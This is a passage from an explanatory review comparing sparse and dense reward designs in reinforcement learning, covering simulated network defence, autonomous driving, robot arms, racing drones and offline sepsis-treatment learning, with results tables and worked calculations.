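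Suppose the limit is 0.5, and the policy and value gradients each have length 0.5 and are at right angles. Their combined length is 0.71, so the software scales both down by about 30%, which reduces the policy gradient to 0.35. If the value estimates are far off and their gradient has length 5, the combined length is 5.02, and the policy gradient shrinks to 0.05. The policy then moves a seventh as far, although the agent's experience contained the same information about which actions were better.

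Bates and colleagues found this problem when they shifted the sparse positive reward by various constants. They report that large errors in the value estimates used up the shared limit and made learning highly ineffective. They then gave the policy and the value estimate separate networks and separate limits, and tuned some other training settings. Agents trained with this modified PPO reached or came close to the optimum in most conditions under every shift tested, from adding 0.5 to subtracting 1.5.

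The results with the modified PPO also removed most of the support that the first exception gave to the frequency explanation. On ten computers, with basic actions and the defender moving first, all 25 runs with the unshifted sparse positive reward now reached the optimum, up from 10. The reward was as rare as before, so rarity alone can't have caused the failure. It isn't clear which change to PPO helped. The calculations for the modified version use a discount factor of 0.92, whereas the main experiments used 0.99. If the agents also trained with 0.92, they looked about 12 steps ahead instead of 100, which might make it easier to learn from a reward that depends on the attacker's random pauses. Bates and colleagues didn't report the same test on 20 or 50 computers.

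The modified version of PPO wasn't always better. In the condition with decoys and a random order of moves, the unshifted sparse positive reward scored 2.69 under the modified version, worse than the 0.99 under standard PPO. The ratio between the lengths of the value and policy gradients didn't predict the scores either. With no shift, the value gradient was 4.3 times as long as the policy gradient, the lowest of the five ratios, and Bates and colleagues suggest this is why the sparse positive reward may be uniquely preferable. But three of the four shifted versions scored slightly better than the unshifted one in the condition with decoys and random move order. Only the largest shift, with a ratio of 14.4, did much worse, at 4.98.

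### How much of the gap is due to reward size

The comparison of shifts under modified PPO includes no dense rewards, so it can't show whether dense agents would also have improved. They might have gained the most, since their rewards cover the widest range. Only the dense reward's range grows with the network, so a problem with large values could also explain why the gap between sparse and dense agents widened on larger networks.

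Two results suggest that reward size isn't the whole explanation. When Bates and colleagues subtracted 1 from the sparse positive reward under standard PPO, a permanently compromised network scored −100 instead of 0. All 25 runs still reached the optimum with the attacker moving first, so shared clipping doesn't make training fail after every such shift. With basic actions and the defender first, the shift raised the number of optimal runs from 10 to 20. The other result comes from DQN, which has no separate policy and so no shared clipping limit. With the attacker moving first, the dense agents' average loss was 1.31 computers with DQN, compared with 4.13 with PPO, so much of the original gap depended on the algorithm. In the random order, a large gap remained even with DQN.

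A direct test would be to divide the dense reward by the number of computers. The agent would receive −0.1 for each compromised computer in a network of ten and −0.02 in a network of fifty, so the reward would always lie between −1 and 0. This would change neither the reward's density nor the best policy. If the gap closed, the size of the reward would be the cause; otherwise, its density or shape would be a better explanation.

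The same researchers had already seen how much reward size can matter. In *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, they retrained the winning PPO agent from CAGE Challenge 2 with rescaled penalties, training each version 15 times and scoring all of them on the standard reward. The attackers were B-line, as in MiniCAGE, and Meander, which doesn't know the layout and searches each subnet thoroughly before moving on. The table shows average scores over 100 steps; closer to zero is better.

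| Penalties during training | Against B-line | Against Meander |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: 0.1, 1 and 10 | −16.0 | −17.0 |
| All divided by ten | −15.9 | −43.7 |
| All multiplied by ten | −16.1 | −17.2 |
| Scaled unevenly: 0.1, 10 and 100 | −15.7 | −42.2 |

Dividing every penalty by ten can't change the best policy, so the loss of 27 points against Meander must come from how the agents learned. Uneven scaling may also have changed the best policy, because it made user machines matter a tenth as much relative to everything else. Against B-line, all four versions ended about equal, but the agents with larger penalties learned faster at first and those with divided penalties learned slowest.

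Scaling all the penalties by the same factor hurt performance when it made them smaller, but not when it made them larger. This is the opposite of what one would expect if dense rewards fail because they are too large. The agent used a different PPO implementation with different settings, which may explain the result. A fair comparison of sparse and dense rewards would have to test several sizes of each, because any single choice could favour one of them.

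The researchers also tried adding a positive reward whenever the standard reward was 0, meaning that nothing had gone wrong in that step. This is similar to adding a sparse positive reward to the dense one. An added reward of 0.1 changed the scores to −15.5 against B-line and −17.0 against Meander, and a reward of 1 changed them to −15.8 and −17.2. The researchers describe the gains against B-line as not statistically significant. Agents with a curiosity bonus did slightly worse than the baseline against both attackers, perhaps because the baseline had already learned every strategy available to it.

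This agent is also a useful benchmark for MiniCAGE. It scored −13.8 against B-line in the competition's version of the simulator and −16.0 after retraining on the corrected version. Fixing the bugs therefore lowered its score by about two points, far too little to explain why the standard-reward agents in MiniCAGE scored about −99. The stronger agent had better-tuned settings and a hand-written rule for choosing decoys. It remains unknown whether a sparse reward would improve an agent this strong.

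*Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* calls the CAGE 2 reward sparse, while the 2026 study calls the same reward dense. Both descriptions are reasonable, because how dense the reward is in practice depends on how well the agent is doing. The formula has many terms, but a defender that keeps the attacker out and seldom restores anything receives 0 on most steps.

### Rare failures in MiniCAGE

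Bates and colleagues claim that sparse rewards lead to lower-risk policies. Their PPO results in Yawning Titan support this, though every computer in that environment has the same value and none is critical. In MiniCAGE, the PPO agents trained on the sparse positive reward had a worst-case score of 3.11 compromised machines, compared with 2.02 for the standard reward. With DQN, the scores were 2.97 and 2.32. The sparse agents did slightly better on average but worse in the bad episodes, which matter most in a safety-critical task.

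They kept the attacker out of most enterprise machines but let it disrupt the operational server more often, 0.28 times per episode instead of 0.03. An average of 0.28 could mean one brief disruption in about a quarter of episodes or a long outage in a few. If all the disruptions fell in the worst 5% of episodes, those episodes would average between five and six disruptions each. The published averages don't distinguish these cases, but the difference would matter a great deal to a factory owner.

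The sparse positive reward may be one reason for the disruptions. It falls to 0 once the attacker takes an enterprise machine, and stays at 0 if the attacker goes on to disrupt the server. The agent therefore has a reason to drive the attacker back, but no additional reason to protect the server in the meantime. Agents trained on the sparse positive-negative reward, which penalises disruption, suffered 2.56 disruptions per episode, about nine times as many as agents trained without the penalty. Bates and colleagues do not explain this difference, although the penalty should reduce disruptions.

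The researchers give two possible reasons for the sparse agents' poor results in the worst episodes. One is insufficient exploration, which better training settings might fix. This is plausible, because an agent that usually confines the attacker to the user machines gets little practice at defending the server. Starting some training episodes with the attacker already in the enterprise subnet would test the idea.

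The other possibility is that sacrificing the enterprise machines and keeping the attacker stuck there protects the server best. Bates and colleagues call this "untenable for real-world cyber defence", but whether it is depends on what the organisation stands to lose. A factory might accept it if stopped production is by far its largest cost, whereas a company with confidential records on its enterprise machines would not.

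On the standard reward, the sparse positive agents lost about 137 points per episode and the standard agents about 99. By the published counts, disruptions can't explain this difference. At 10 points each, 0.28 disruptions account for only 2.8 points, and the sparse agents lost fewer points for restoring. Either they lost points in some other way or the scores and counts come from different sets of agents.

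### Do sparse rewards make agents use costly actions sparingly?

Bates and colleagues also say that sparse rewards can lead agents to use costly actions sparingly, even when the reward does not penalise those actions. The table shows how often PPO agents restored a machine in a 100-step episode. The Yawning Titan figures are for the extended actions, and the complex dense reward in MiniCAGE is the standard CAGE 2 reward.

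| Task | Sparse positive | Sparse positive-negative | Dense negative | Complex dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yawning Titan, attacker first | 100 | 100 | 88.4 | 81.3 |
| Yawning Titan, defender first | 0.6 | 32.7 | 59.8 | 41.1 |
| Yawning Titan, random order | 59.1 | 73.5 | 89.4 | 80.7 |
| MiniCAGE | 66.3 | 75.2 | Not tested | 85.6 |

The sparse positive agents restored least in three of the four tasks. In the fourth, they and the sparse positive-negative agents restored most. They behaved this way because placing decoys keeps the network clean when the defender moves first, while restoring keeps it clean when the attacker does.

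When two policies are equally effective, a sparse reward does not favour the one that restores machines less often. With the defender moving first, agents trained on either of the two best sparse rewards lost fewer than one computer on average, but one group restored machines about 50 times as often as the other. Adding action penalties to the dense reward reduced restoring in all three Yawning Titan conditions, by 7 to 19 actions per episode. If restoring a machine does interrupt people's work, a penalty is a more dependable way to limit restoring than a sparse reward alone.

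A low number of Restore actions doesn't necessarily mean that an agent is defending the network well. In MiniCAGE, the agents trained on the sparse negative reward restored least, 28.6 times per episode, but they also had the worst ground truth score and the most disruptions, 4.93 per episode.

### The missing test of the starting state

Bates and colleagues changed how often agents received the sparse positive reward by varying the order of moves and the available actions. But every Yawning Titan episode started with a clean network, so the experiments did not test whether starting in or near the goal state is why sparse rewards work well. An agent can start in the goal state and still rarely receive a reward, as happened when the defender moved first with basic actions.

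The random order comes closest to testing recovery, because the defender sometimes falls behind and has to get back to a clean network. The wide gap between the best and the average sparse positive run on 50 computers suggests that many agents failed to learn to recover. But the dense negative agents did even worse on average, and two attacks in a row make the task harder whatever the reward.

A better experiment would keep the network, attacker and rewards the same and vary only the number of computers compromised at the start. In a network of ten computers, a researcher could train separate groups of agents starting with zero, three, six and nine compromised. If the starting-state explanation is right, the sparse positive reward should lose its advantage as the number rises, and the dense reward should eventually do better. The attacker would have to be weaker than usual, or the episodes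 longer, because an attacker that strikes on 90% of steps undoes almost all of the defender's progress. If it struck on half of the steps, a defender that restored one computer per step could clean a fully compromised network in about 20 steps.

Each group's score would also need to be compared with the best possible score from the same start. A defender that begins with nine compromised computers will lose more on average than one that begins with none, even if it has learned the task perfectly.

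MiniCAGE shows that whether an episode starts in the goal state depends partly on how the designer defines the goal. *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that the simulator's designers gave the attacker its permanent foothold "to prevent trivial defence strategies". Bates and colleagues left the foothold out of the goal, which replaced the impossible task of clearing every machine with the task of staying near the starting state. A company with an intruder it can't immediately remove could reward a defender for keeping the intruder contained. That would make the reward easier to earn, but the agent would have no incentive to remove the intruder if that later became possible.

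### Later work on defence rewards

No independent team appears to have repeated the comparison of sparse and dense rewards. Other work on defence agents mostly tries to improve dense rewards or add to them. In *Improving Resilience Against Cyber-attacks via Reward-Shaped Reinforcement Learning*, Dasgupta (2026) periodically added information about the importance of each machine and the state of the network to the reward. This significantly improved learning time and the defenders' effectiveness across several simulated networks. The faster learning is compatible with the findings of Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, who accept that dense rewards can speed up training. The greater effectiveness is evidence that a dense reward can help if it reflects the importance of each machine, which a count of compromised machines does not.

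In *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*, Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a description of the simulator and had it design rewards for attackers and defenders with different styles. These rewards could produce effective defences against varied attackers. Using a language model reduces the work of writing a dense reward, but someone still has to check whether the reward's trade-offs are acceptable.

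Mujtaba and colleagues added database, front-end and authentication servers to CAGE 2 but left them out of the dense reward. PPO agents learned to protect the operational server, but overall damage to the omitted servers was about as high as with a defender that only watched the network. A reward for having no compromised machines would have covered the new servers without anyone having to list them.

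Mujtaba and colleagues propose adjusting the policy after training, and this remained effective as the network grew. The training bonus they tested for comparison is less encouraging for sparse rewards. It rewarded actions that protected the omitted servers, so it mattered only when an attacker threatened them. In a network of 16 machines, the agents chose an action that served the intended priority on about 91% of steps. This share fell rapidly in the largest networks, and Mujtaba and colleagues suspect that the bonus became too sparse, or too small relative to the main reward, to guide learning. In Yawning Titan, by contrast, the sparse positive reward was the only reward.

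Results on CAGE 4 show that stopping training early or relying on a single run can mislead. Rice and colleagues trained the defender KEEP with and without a check for whether an agent was still busy with its last action. The version without the check was ahead in all four pairs of runs after 100 updates, but behind in all four from 200 updates onwards. They continued three runs with the check to 2,000 updates, and the final scores ranged from −190 to −317. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis guarded against variation between runs by training 25 agents per condition. But they trained MiniCAGE agents for a fixed 2.5 million steps, so the small differences between rewards in MiniCAGE could change or reverse with longer training.

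## Comparisons in simulated driving, robot arms and racing drones

Driving to a destination, reaching with a robot arm and drone racing are reach tasks, so a sparse reward should be harder to find than in network defence, which is a stay task. Even so, researchers have reported that simple or sparse rewards beat more detailed ones in all three settings. But they use "sparse" loosely, and two of the rewards that did better arrive quite often.

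### A driving reward based on route completion

Many driving agents learn from a sum of separate terms. A popular example is Roach, an agent for the CARLA driving simulator that Zhang, Liniger and colleagues introduced in *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach* (2021). At each step, its reward adds up five terms:

- **Speed:** 1 − |s − s*| / 6, where s is the car's speed and s* the desired speed, in metres per second.
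- **Position:** −0.5 for each metre between the car and the centre line of its route.
- **Heading:** −1 for each radian (57 degrees) between the car's direction and the road's.
- **Steering:** −0.1 if the steering has changed noticeably since the last step.
- **Ending:** a penalty for a collision, a traffic violation, leaving the route or standing still for more than 90 seconds.

Hand-written rules set the desired speed, which is 6 metres per second on a clear road and falls to 0 as the car approaches an obstacle. Zhang and colleagues warned that the agent learns the mistakes in these rules. Roach slowed down for cars in neighbouring lanes because the rules counted them as obstacles. It also tended to collide after right turns, where the rules failed to detect vehicles and pedestrians on its right.

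Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, replaced the sum with a reward based on a single quantity, the percentage of the route that the car completes during a step (RC):

r = RC × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

Each factor p is 1 while the car obeys a particular rule and lower when the car breaks it. The speeding factor falls to 0 at 8 km/h above the limit, and the lane-position factor falls to 0 at the lane marking. Coming within a second of a predicted collision halves the car's reward for the next 500 steps. Covering one metre of a one-kilometre route earns 0.1 points, or 0.05 if the car is 4 km/h too fast. Serious violations, such as collisions and running a red light, end the episode. T is 1 for those two violations and 0 otherwise.

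This reward is simple and closely aligned with the benchmark's score, but it isn't sparse, because a car that drives properly is rewarded on nearly every step. In *MILER*, Steinecker, Trescher and colleagues (2026) adapted it for real vehicles and called their version dense. The main difference from Roach's reward is that only progress is rewarded, so a car perfectly centred in its lane gets nothing until it moves.

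A car that crashes loses all the progress it could still have made, so ending the episode works as a penalty. With a reward of −1 per step, by contrast, ending the episode early saves the agent from further penalties. However, the progress reward does badly on Knox and colleagues' check for risk tolerance. A car that completes 2% of its route and then crashes earns about 1 point, while a parked car earns 0. The best policy still avoids crashes, but a poor driver never does better by staying parked. Jaeger and colleagues kept the crash penalty small so that untrained agents would not learn to avoid driving.

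### Larger mini-batches reversed the ranking

Jaeger and colleagues trained agents on both rewards with PPO and gave them perfect information about their surroundings. The test had 36 routes of one to two kilometres, each with 5 to 21 dangerous situations, such as another car running a red light. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for every infraction.

PPO collects a batch of experience, splits it into mini-batches and updates the policy once for each. A larger mini-batch averages over more experience, which makes each update less noisy. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the driving score across five training runs.

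| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach (many terms) | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL (route completion) | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

The detailed reward did better with the smaller mini-batch, as earlier driving research would suggest. With the larger mini-batch, its agents hardly learned to drive, while the simple reward's agents improved by 17 points. This difference in how the rewards responded to mini-batch size is more important than the gap between their best results, 38 to 34, which is small given the variation between runs.

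Jaeger and colleagues think the agents trained on the Roach reward got stuck in a local optimum, a policy that is better than all similar policies but worse than some very different one. The formula shows how this can happen. On a clear road, a parked car in the centre of its lane scores 0 on every term. A car that drives perfectly at 6 metres per second scores 1. But a beginner that moves at 3 metres per second, one metre off centre, pointing 0.3 radians off course and jerking the wheel, scores

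0.5 − 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.1 = −0.4

An agent that starts to move before it can steer therefore receives less reward than one that stays parked. It may get past this stage by luck if its updates are noisy, but it may remain parked if they are smoother. Under the CaRL reward, the same clumsy driving scores slightly higher than parking, at least until the car leaves its lane or crashes.

The experiment doesn't show that this is the whole explanation. Jaeger and colleagues enlarged the mini-batches by collecting four times as much experience before each round of updates. If the total amount of experience stayed the same, the policy received a quarter as many updates. By the end of training, the Roach agents had begun to accelerate but could not yet steer, so some might have learned to drive with more time.

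The Roach reward was also sensitive to other training settings. Policies trained with it scored 22 with the original settings and 34 with settings developed for Atari games. When the researchers changed only the learning rate and its schedule to the Atari values, the score fell to 2. Another combination of settings might therefore make the Roach reward work with large mini-batches too.

### Waiting at green lights

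Some agents trained on the Roach reward learned to stop at green lights. At a red light, the desired speed is 0, so a stationary car earns the highest possible speed reward, 1, at every step. When the light is green, the car earns 0 if it stays still. Lights in CARLA are often red for a long time and green only briefly. If a light is red for 30 seconds and green for 10, a car that never moves earns an average of 0.75 per step with no risk of a collision.

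The rule that ends an episode after 90 seconds without movement does little to prevent this. The simulator runs ten steps per second during training, so the episode ends 900 steps after the car stops. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 1 that far ahead counts for about 0.0001.

Many agents eventually learned not to wait at green lights, but even fully trained agents slowed down as they approached one. In one example, the car slowed from 4 to 3 metres per second before a green light and sped up to 5 after passing it. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that it was trying to catch the next red light. The CaRL reward removes this incentive because a route is worth at most 100 points and waiting earns none.

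### More data and a second simulator

Large mini-batches matter because they let many simulators collect experience in parallel. Jaeger and colleagues increased training from 10 million steps to 300 million and the mini-batch to 16,384, which took a week on eight graphics processors. The driving score rose from 31 to 64. (The starting point was below 38 because they had given the agent a wider but less detailed view, which made the task harder to learn.)

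Roach scored 22, and the final agent hit other vehicles about 85% less often. This comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the reward, because the final agent also had 30 times as much experience, a wider view and better training settings, and nobody trained a matching agent on the Roach reward. A planner with hand-written rules scored higher than both, at 73, but it received information about upcoming situations that no real car would have.

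The results from nuPlan, a simulator based on recordings of real traffic, complicate the case for simple rewards. Each nuPlan episode lasts 15 seconds, even if the car finishes its route earlier. Under the CaRL reward, the car could not lose points once it had finished, so agents drove aggressively to finish quickly. Jaeger and colleagues fixed this by awarding 60 of the 100 available points for completing the episode without a serious violation.

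They also tried a reward that added separate terms for progress, distance from collisions, speed limits and comfort, in the same proportions as nuPlan's own score. Agents trained with it scored 93.9 points against the simple reward's 91.3 when the other traffic replayed the recordings, and 93.1 against 90.6 when other cars reacted. These agents trained for twice as long, so the reward may not explain all of the improvement. Still, adding the terms together didn't prevent the agents from learning to drive well.

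Jaeger and colleagues attribute this to the starting state. In nuPlan, the car begins at the speed of the human driver in the recording, so it can't remain parked. When they tried the same kind of reward in CARLA, where agents can learn to stay still, performance got worse. The starting state therefore matters for detailed rewards as well as sparse ones, because it can put the agent past a local optimum where it would otherwise get stuck.

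Steinecker and colleagues also faced the parking problem. They phased in penalties for collisions, unsafe speeds and rough driving over the first 2% of training, because an agent that faced the full penalties at once might learn to stand still. After a billion simulated steps, their policy drove two real vehicles for 17.3 km around a test track without human intervention, at up to 33.6 km/h. One vehicle stopped during its last lap, probably because rain and poor light made a gap look too narrow. The trial shows that a policy trained mainly to make progress can work outside a simulator, but it didn't test another reward for comparison.

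### Robot arms that lose a point at every step

An earlier study of robot arms used a truly sparse reward. Vasan and colleagues trained a simulated two-joint arm to move its fingertip to a target in three versions of the task.

| Version | Reward at each step | When the episode ends |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding | +1 on the target, otherwise minus the distance to it | After 1,000 steps |
| Contact | +1 on the target, otherwise 0 | After 1,000 steps |
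| Minimum-time | −1 | When the fingertip reaches the target and almost stops |

Thirty agents trained on each version with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that stores past experience and learns from random samples of it. The easy task had a large target, and the hard task had a small one. The agents with the guiding reward learned fastest, and those with the minimum-time reward learned slowest and least steadily.

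After training, however, the minimum-time agents reached the target about three times as fast as the others on the easy task and twice as fast on the hard one, and they stayed on it longer. When scored by the guiding reward, they matched the agents trained on that reward in the easy task and beat them in the hard one, which is stronger evidence than a higher score on their own reward would have been.

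Sparsity alone can't explain the advantage, because the contact reward is also sparse. Its agents did about as well as the guiding agents or slightly better, but clearly worse than the minimum-time agents. In theory, the contact and minimum-time rewards should even favour the same behaviour. Suppose the arm arrives after n steps and then stays on the target. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a long episode, the returns are

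contact: 100 × 0.99ⁿ

minimum-time: 100 × 0.99ⁿ − 100

The two returns always differ by 100, so both rank arrival times in the same order, and something else about the training must have made the difference. One possible cause is how episodes end. A minimum-time agent starts a new attempt as soon as it succeeds, whereas the other agents spend the rest of the 1,000 steps near a target they have already reached. The minimum-time agents also had to slow down before an arrival counted, which probably helped them stay on the target. A penalty at every step can also encourage exploration. Vasan and colleagues changed all of these together, so their results support the minimum-time version of the task as a whole.

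### How often an untrained arm reaches the goal

Vasan and colleagues counted how often the untrained policy reached the goal by chance in 20,000 steps, and used that count to predict which minimum-time tasks an agent could learn.

The number of hits depends partly on the time limit for an attempt. When the time runs out, the target stays where it is but the arm moves to a new starting position, so the limit affects how many different starting states the agent tries. A short limit may cut off attempts that were about to succeed, while a long one may leave the arm stuck in an unhelpful position. Changing the limit doesn't change the task, because the agent still loses a point per step until it reaches the target, plus a penalty for each reset.

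As a rule of thumb, they required an average of ten hits in 20,000 steps, or one in every 2,000. SAC learned from batches of 256 stored steps, so about one update in eight would include a successful arrival. The threshold is a practical estimate for this algorithm and these settings, and another algorithm might need more or fewer hits.

They then chose time limits for four real robots that learned from camera images.

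| Robot and goal | Time limit in steps | Hits per 20,000 steps | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franka arm, bean bag on a table | 75 | 12.6 | 60,000 |
| | 150 | 13.0 | |
| | 750 | 7.8 | |
| UR5 arm, red shape on a screen | 150 | 14.4 | 100,000 |
| Create wheeled robot, green sticky note | 333 | 18.8 | 100,000 |
| Vector wheeled robot, its charger | 300 | 11.0 | 160,000 |

All four robots learned their tasks from scratch, with at most about 4.4 hours of movement each, not counting resets and charging. Three of them were tested only with time limits that met the threshold, so the trials provide little evidence of how badly a robot would do below it.

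On the two real arms, Vasan and colleagues also compared the minimum-time policies with policies trained on a guiding reward. The minimum-time policies were again faster and stayed on the target longer, but only marginally, whereas the gains in simulation were threefold and twofold.

### Later tests with larger workspaces

Weihing and Eivazi (2026), in *Learning Reach-Avoid Task with Reinforcement Learning*, came to the opposite conclusion about sparse rewards. Their simulated robot arms had to reach a one-centimetre target anywhere in their workspace without hitting themselves. With a reward of +1 at the target and 0 elsewhere, the agents failed to learn. With a dense reward, a UR5e arm reached the target in 96.1% of episodes and a Franka arm in 98.8%.

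The reason was that the untrained policy reached the target in only 0.006% of episodes. Each episode lasted 125 steps, so the agent needed about 2 million steps on average to earn its first reward. That is about 0.01 hits per 20,000 steps, a thousandth of Vasan and colleagues' threshold. The result contradicts any general claim that sparse rewards are better, but it is expected given the low goal-hit rate. It also doesn't directly test the minimum-time version, because the sparse reward was the contact type.

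The minimum-time version might have brought back the early-crash problem, because a collision ended the episode. Weihing and Eivazi saw this problem when they set a large penalty for acceleration and the arm learned to collide immediately.

Their successful dense reward was exp(−20d), where d is the distance to the target in metres. It equals 0.82 at one centimetre, 0.14 at ten centimetres and 0.00005 at half a metre. An arm that stayed in its starting position was 86 centimetres from the target on average, where the reward is practically zero. The reward may therefore have worked mostly by surrounding a tiny target with a much larger region that the arm could find by chance, although in principle the formula gives feedback at every distance.

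When Weihing and Eivazi added an obstacle, a different reward was slightly safer than the exponential one. It combined a bonus for reaching the target with a term that rose steadily as the arm got closer. Agents trained with it learned a little more slowly, but ended with 1.5% fewer self-collisions and 1% fewer collisions with the obstacle. Weihing and Eivazi call this reward "semi-sparse", although it changes with every movement towards or away from the target.

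The size of the workspace and the range of starting positions had much larger effects. After 1.5 million training steps, agents reached the target every time in a 30-centimetre cube often used for research, but the same agents succeeded in only 4% of episodes in the full workspace. Another group trained in the full workspace but started from a limited range of joint positions. When these agents started from the full range, their success rate fell from 98.9% to 60.1% and self-collisions rose from 1% to 17.8%, an increase that tests from the limited range would have missed.

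In other recent comparisons, dense rewards usually sped up early learning, but sparse rewards did not have the large final advantage that Vasan and colleagues found.

- In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent learned to turn a crystal to a target orientation. With −1 per step and +100 at the target, it learned more slowly than with a dense reward but performed equally well by the end.
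- *WoVR* (2026) found the same pattern when fine-tuning robot policies in a learned simulator. The dense reward came from a large vision-language model, which made collecting experience about three times slower, so the researchers used the sparse reward in their main experiments.
- For several robot arms working together, *RoboBallet* (2025) reports that a sparse reward with hindsight relabelling did about as well as a carefully tuned shaped reward.

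*AtomicRL* (2026) suggests why the benefit of dense rewards fades. In robot tasks with many stages, feedback on every small movement helped while the policy rarely succeeded. As the policy improved, the same feedback diluted the reward for finishing and encouraged small local gains. With the paper's training method, rewards for completing whole subtasks worked better than denser ones. The researchers therefore gradually reduced the weight of the dense reward during training, so that the reward for success mattered most at the end.

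### Drones that race each other

A racing drone has to fly through a series of gates as fast as possible. Researchers usually reward it at every step for getting closer to the next gate. Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, asked whether drones could learn from the outcome of a race instead.

Their sparse reward gives 10 points for passing a gate in the lead, 5 for passing it behind the rival and 50 for completing a lap first. It also deducts points for crashes and for commanding fast rotations. It is less sparse than a reward for winning alone, because the drone can earn points six times per lap and the rotation penalty applies at every step.

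The researchers compared four ways of training:

| | Trained alone | Trained against a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Progress reward | Dense single-agent | Dense multi-agent, with an added reward for overtaking |
| Gate and lap reward | Sparse single-agent | Sparse multi-agent |

The drones flew on two tracks, a figure of eight and a more complex course, each with and without obstacles. The obstacles forced a drone to move away from the next gate before reaching it. The table shows how drones that were trained alone performed in simulation, over 50 attempts at three laps in each condition.

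| Track | Reward | Seconds per lap | Collisions in 50 attempts | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure of eight | Progress | 4.76 | 0 | 100% |
| | Sparse | 5.29 | 0 | 100% |
| Figure of eight, obstacles | Progress | None completed | 175 | 0% |
| | Sparse | 5.72 | 12 | 98% |
| Complex | Progress | 5.68 | 1 | 98% |
| | Sparse | 6.42 | 16 | 94% |
| Complex, obstacles | Progress | None completed | 0 | 0% |
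| | Sparse | 10.08 | 69 | 0% |

On open tracks, drones trained with the progress reward flew faster. With obstacles, that reward failed completely, while the sparse reward still worked on the simpler track. Pasumarti and colleagues explain that the progress reward discourages a drone from moving away from a gate, which it must do to get round an obstacle.

The discouragement is mostly temporary, however. Suppose a drone is three metres from a gate and has to back off to four metres before flying round an obstacle. It loses 1 point and then gains 4, for the same total of 3 that it would earn on a straight path. Apart from a small loss from discounting, the detour doesn't reduce the drone's total reward, just as with potential-based shaping. But a drone that hasn't yet found the way round gets only the loss. The reward may therefore have stopped the drones from finding a good policy without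 making that policy any less valuable.

### What competition adds

Drones trained with the sparse reward but no rival got round the obstacles on the figure of eight, but they were slower than drones trained with the progress reward and never completed three laps of the complex track with obstacles.

Racing against a rival makes a drone's reward depend more on its speed. Both tracks require six gate passes per lap. A drone that leads throughout a lap earns 6 × 10 + 50 = 110 points before penalties, while one that follows throughout earns 30. A drone without a rival presumably counts as leading at every gate and earns 110 at any speed, so only discounting rewards it for flying faster. If the rival is also learning, the speed needed to win keeps rising, but the drone can still win some of the time.

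The drones trained with competition and the sparse reward won an average of 91% of simulated head-to-head races, including races on tracks with obstacles. Against drones trained alone with the dense reward, they won all 50 races on the open figure of eight and 42 of 50 on the open complex track. The benefit came from combining competition with a reward for the outcome, since adding competition to the progress reward did not help. Drones trained with competition and the progress reward often lost more races than those trained alone, and they still failed when there were obstacles.

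The test favoured the competitive drones in two ways. They had trained for head-to-head racing, while the drones trained alone had never faced a rival. The researchers also kept only the drone that had earned more reward from each pair trained together. Neither advantage explains why the progress drones could not complete a lap with obstacles even when flying alone.

Pasumarti and colleagues then flew the policies on real 32-gram drones. The competitive sparse policy's average speed differed from its simulated speed by 0.43 metres per second, compared with 0.76 for the dense single-agent policy, and it crashed less often. It was also the only policy to complete the figure of eight with obstacles. But each pairing raced only three times. Two equally good drones would produce a 3–0 result one time in four, so the result of any one pairing is weak evidence of which policy is better.

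The competitive sparse drone crashed in all three real races against the dense multi-agent drone, which flew erratically. In two of them it had a clear lead when it crashed. It had never trained against such an opponent. A policy that learns from competition may depend on its rivals behaving as they did in training, which matters more on a public road than on a race track.

Rewarding victory also produced tactics that would be unacceptable in most safety-critical tasks. In one real race, a drone defended its narrow lead by flying wide into a gate, which forced its rival into the frame. The reward penalised a drone for crashing but not for making another drone crash. The drones flew more cautiously once their opponent had crashed, with a top speed of 8.7 metres per second instead of 9.9, because they no longer needed to take risks to win.

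### Early success and enough data

Only the robot-arm study tested a reward that stays constant until the arm reaches the goal. In CaRL, the agent receives a reward for almost every metre it drives, and the drones receive one at each gate. Together, the three studies support rewarding agents for results more strongly than they support making rewards rare.

In all three settings, the agents could earn some reward, or reach the goal, before they had learned to do the task well. The cars earned their first reward as soon as they moved forward in their lane. The drones had a gate to aim for every second or so, and didn't need to finish a lap to learn. The real arms reached their targets by accident at least ten times in 20,000 steps under most of the time limits tested. Weihing and Eivazi's agents lacked this early success, since even 100 million steps of their untrained policy would contain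 only about 50 hits.

The simpler rewards also outperformed the dense ones only with enough data. The arms trained with the minimum-time reward were behind for much of training, and the CaRL reward did worse at the smaller mini-batch size. A researcher who had stopped early or tested only the usual settings would have chosen the dense reward. Training was easy to continue in simulators, and the real robots could fail thousands of times because missing a bean bag does no harm.

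## Reward choice when training on hospital records

Hospitals can't let a program experiment on patients, so researchers train treatment policies on past patients' records. Two of the most studied problems are treating sepsis, a severe infection with organ failure, and choosing settings for mechanical ventilators.

### Learning without trying anything

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017) uses the records of 17,898 intensive-care patients, 2,315 of whom died. It divides up to 72 hours of each stay into four-hour steps. The state consists of 48 measurements, such as blood pressure and age. Each action combines one of five dose levels of intravenous fluid with one of five dose levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, so there are 25 possible actions.

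Q-learning can use hospital records because each update needs only a state, an action, a reward and the next state, whoever chose the action. But the agent can't test its estimates by trying treatments. In a simulator, an agent that overestimates a treatment tries it, gets a poor result and lowers its estimate. With fixed records, the error remains if no doctor used that treatment in that state. The agent also picks the treatment with the highest estimate, so it tends to favour those it has overestimated. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, note that this can happen even if every recorded treatment was the best possible one.

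A common remedy is to keep the policy close to what doctors do. In *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Ding and colleagues (2019) barred their deep Q-network from taking any action that doctors had chosen less than 1% of the time in the 300 most similar cases.

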